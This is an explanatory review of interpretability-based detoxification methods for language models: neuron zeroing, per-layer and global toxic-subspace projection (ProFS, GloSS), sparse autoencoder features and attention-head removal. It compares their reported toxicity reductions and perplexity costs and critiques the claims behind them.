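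Yang and colleagues object to the original account of DPO partly because it assumes that each neuron has a single meaning, which earlier work on superposition disputes. The objection is reasonable, but the extent to which neurons have several meanings is an empirical question. Neuron 770 in GPT-2 Medium promotes almost nothing except obscenities and words like "garbage", so some neurons do look specialised. Superposition would explain why deleting neurons like this one isn't enough to eliminate toxicity, and why zeroing a thousand of them noticeably harmed ordinary text.

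### Removing directions from every layer

If many neurons contribute to a toxic direction, it makes sense to remove the direction and keep the neurons. A projection does this by subtracting from each value vector its component along that direction. For example, if the toxic direction is (1, 0), the value vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -0.5) become (0, 0.5) and (0, -0.5), and no weighted sum of them has a component along the toxic direction.

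ProFS, the method of Uppaal and colleagues, looks for toxic directions separately in each layer. It runs 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through the model and subtracts the harmless embedding from the toxic one in each pair, which should cancel what they share. It also removes the average harmless embedding, which mostly represents punctuation and common words. Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in the differences, and ProFS removes the top two from the MLP value vectors in GPT-2 Medium, or the top ten in larger models. It edits only the middle and later layers.

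In layer 14 of GPT-2, the first direction promotes obscenities and the second promotes words such as "damn", "stupid" and "kinda". The third promotes "disclaimer" and "Opinion", which explains why Uppaal and colleagues stopped at two.

ProFS removed two directions per layer from GPT-2 Medium, which lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, a reduction of 44%, and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. Duan and colleagues, who used the same prompts and scorer and had a matching baseline, reduced toxicity by only about 17% by zeroing the 500 most toxic-looking neurons. Without ProFS's averaging step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

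ProFS uses a projection, so it removes a neuron's push against obscenities as well as a push toward them. Similarly, reversing the labels of a sentence pair leaves the directions from the decomposition unchanged, because it only changes the sign of one row in the matrix of differences. Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS worked almost as well with half of the pairs mislabelled.

### One toxic subspace for the whole model

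Duan and colleagues argue that ProFS picks up noise in layers that do little to express toxicity. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the top direction in layer 21 promotes obscenities, but the one in layer 27 promotes "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Their method, GloSS (ACL 2026), therefore builds one toxic subspace for the whole model.

GloSS starts with candidate directions from every layer, found in the same way as in ProFS. It projects each candidate onto the vocabulary and counts how many of its top tokens are on a list of banned words. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates and reduces them to a few main directions, u_1 to u_r, at right angles to one another. Finally, it edits the matrix V, whose columns are a layer's value vectors:

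P = u_1 u_1ᵀ + … + u_r u_rᵀ

V' = (I - P) V

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P extracts the part of a vector that lies in the toxic subspace. The edit uses the same P in every layer from a chosen layer onward. The subspace has 5 to 14 dimensions, or 0.12% to 0.47% of the stream's width.

The table shows average Detoxify scores on the challenge prompts. The random subspace has the same number of dimensions as the toxic one and is orthogonal to it.

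| Model | Dimensions removed | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | GloSS | Random subspace | Perplexity before | Perplexity after GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 2,560 | 0.471 | 0.368 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 11.85 | 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 4,096 | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.462 | 10.60 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 of 5,120 | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 9.67 | 10.14 |
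| GPT-J-6B | 5 of 4,096 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.458 | 13.24 | 14.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 4,096 | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 9.71 | 11.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 3,584 | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.414 | 15.76 | 17.37 |

GloSS removed 38% to 54% of the toxicity. Removing a random subspace hardly changed toxicity, so disturbing the model alone can't explain the reduction. The earlier subtraction experiments lacked this control. Removing the random subspace also raised Llama's perplexity to 12.57, more than removing the toxic one did. Removing seven random dimensions out of 4,096 should hardly matter, and Duan and colleagues don't explain why it did.

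The evidence that the subspace is global is weaker. Duan and colleagues took a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100 and added it to the average stream in the first and last layers. The top tokens in the vocabulary projection became obscene. But that projection is linear, so adding a large enough multiple of an obscene direction will produce obscene tokens at any layer, whether or not the layer uses that direction. The similarity between the extracted directions is better evidence, since the five most toxic directions in GPT-2 come from layers between 14 and 21 and are nearly identical. This supports a direction shared by the middle and later layers, but not by the whole model.

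The comparison with ProFS is also mixed. In Llama and Gemma, both methods edited the same range of layers. GloSS did clearly better in Llama, but the two methods were almost equal in Gemma. When Duan and colleagues skipped the ranking by banned words, the global subspace did worse than ProFS in four of the six models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing directions whose token lists are obscene, and less from using the same directions in every layer.

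This choice also affects the kind of toxicity GloSS removes. After the prompt "I'm sick of all the politically correct", the unedited Qwen3-8B continued with "crap" and complaints about other people. The edited model continued with "language" and complained about people who are afraid of causing offence. The toxicity score fell from 0.955 to 0.091, although the text was still hostile.

About half of the toxicity on the challenge prompts remained in every model. The projection stops the edited MLP layers from writing along the removed directions, so the remaining toxicity must come from other directions, earlier MLP layers or attention.

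### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes the residual stream as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. For each entry in the dictionary, called a feature, it computes a strength h_f, which is zero for most features on any given token. It then approximates the stream as

x ≈ b + h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + … + h_N d_N

where d_f is the direction of feature f and b is a constant. This resembles the output of an MLP layer, but researchers train the dictionary so that few features are active at once. A feature therefore tends to have a clearer meaning than a neuron, which makes features a natural place to look for compact toxicity.

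In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested this with existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed in a string of offensive words, picked the features that responded most strongly or most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. This left three to eight features in each layer they studied.

Setting these features to zero in one layer lowered toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Yang and colleagues measured a baseline toxicity of 0.488 for Gemma-2-2B with the same scorer, prompts and output length. If Goyal and colleagues' baseline was similar, zeroing the features removed only 10% to 16% of Gemma's toxicity. Zeroing a few features still lowered toxicity more than patching Gemma's 256 most toxic neurons, although patching is a gentler edit.

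Goyal and colleagues got much larger reductions by subtracting a feature's direction from the residual stream at every token, scaled to between 0.5 and 2.5 times the feature's highest strength in the autoencoder's training data. At 2.5 times, Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11, and a language model's ratings of 250 outputs showed little loss of fluency. GPT-2 Small's toxicity fell almost to zero, but nearly all its text was incoherent at 1.5 times and above. Its scores on standard question-answering tests barely changed, so such tests can miss incoherent writing.

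Zeroing a feature, like zeroing a neuron, removes only its own contribution. Zeroing it in only one layer also lets later layers add toxicity again, so one would expect a partial effect.

The number of toxic features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. Goyal and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma. Subtracting the best single feature of the larger autoencoder left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than subtracting the best one of the smaller, apparently because the larger autoencoder had split a broad toxic feature into several narrow ones. Subtracting the sum of the narrow features reduced the gap to 0.01. We therefore can't infer how many toxic concepts the model has from a count of toxic features.

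### Attention heads

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for toxicity in attention heads, which move information between tokens. They ranked each head by its "probability of necessity and sufficiency", the probability that a text would be toxic if a given feature of the head's output were present and harmless if it were absent. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so they estimated a lower bound with a linear model that accounts for factors common to all heads, such as topic. They say this doesn't fully establish causation.

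They therefore checked the ranking by removing heads from LLaMA-3-8B, which has 1,024 of them.

| Heads removed | Toxicity, ranked by necessity and sufficiency | Perplexity | Toxicity, ranked by probe accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

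Removing the top 36 heads lowered toxicity by 16% and raised perplexity by 24%. Heads that merely distinguish toxic from harmless text were much worse targets. Selecting neurons by what they detect has a similar problem.

Wang and colleagues describe the 36 heads they selected as a minimal set that is necessary and sufficient for toxicity. The removal experiment doesn't support such a strong description, because 84% of the toxicity remained without those heads. Shifting the heads' outputs towards their values on harmless text lowered toxicity by 27%, more than removing the heads did. As with neurons and features, such a shift can suppress toxicity that the heads didn't cause.

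These prompts come from ToxiGen, whose hostile statements often contain no obscenities, so the results don't measure how much attention contributes to swearing on the challenge prompts. They do show that edits outside the MLP layers can also affect toxicity, so some of the toxicity that remains after removing toxic value vectors may come from attention heads.

### Few directions can still involve many neurons

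The removal experiments can be compared roughly, although the models and prompts differ.

| What the edit removes | Study | Model | Amount | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Duan and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 500 of 98,304 | 17% |
| Directions, chosen per layer | Uppaal and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 2 of 1,024 in each edited layer | 44% |
| Directions, the same in all edited layers | Duan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 4,096 | 43% |
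| Autoencoder features | Goyal and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 3 to 8 in one layer | roughly 10% to 16% |
| Attention heads | Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | 36 of 1,024 | 16% |

Toxicity looks most compact when we count directions, but it can still be spread over many neurons, because every neuron in a layer can write a little along the same direction. A random value vector in Llama would have about 4% of its length inside the toxic subspace. The projection removes that part from every value vector in the edited layers, so it changes hundreds of thousands of neurons even though the subspace has only seven dimensions.

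With several toxic directions, it also becomes unclear which neurons count as toxic. In most of the GloSS models, one of the two leading directions mainly promotes obscenities and the other sexual terms. Suppose a neuron's value vector has components 0.8 and -0.6 along these directions. With a positive coefficient, the neuron makes obscenities more likely and sexual terms less likely, and with a negative coefficient it does the reverse.

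With three directions, Yang and colleagues found such conflicts in 74.7% of GPT-2 Medium's value vectors, about what chance would produce. With seven directions, only 1 random vector in 64 would have the same sign on all of them. Zeroing a neuron with mixed signs makes one kind of offensive word less likely and another more likely, whereas a projection removes both parts and keeps the rest of the vector.
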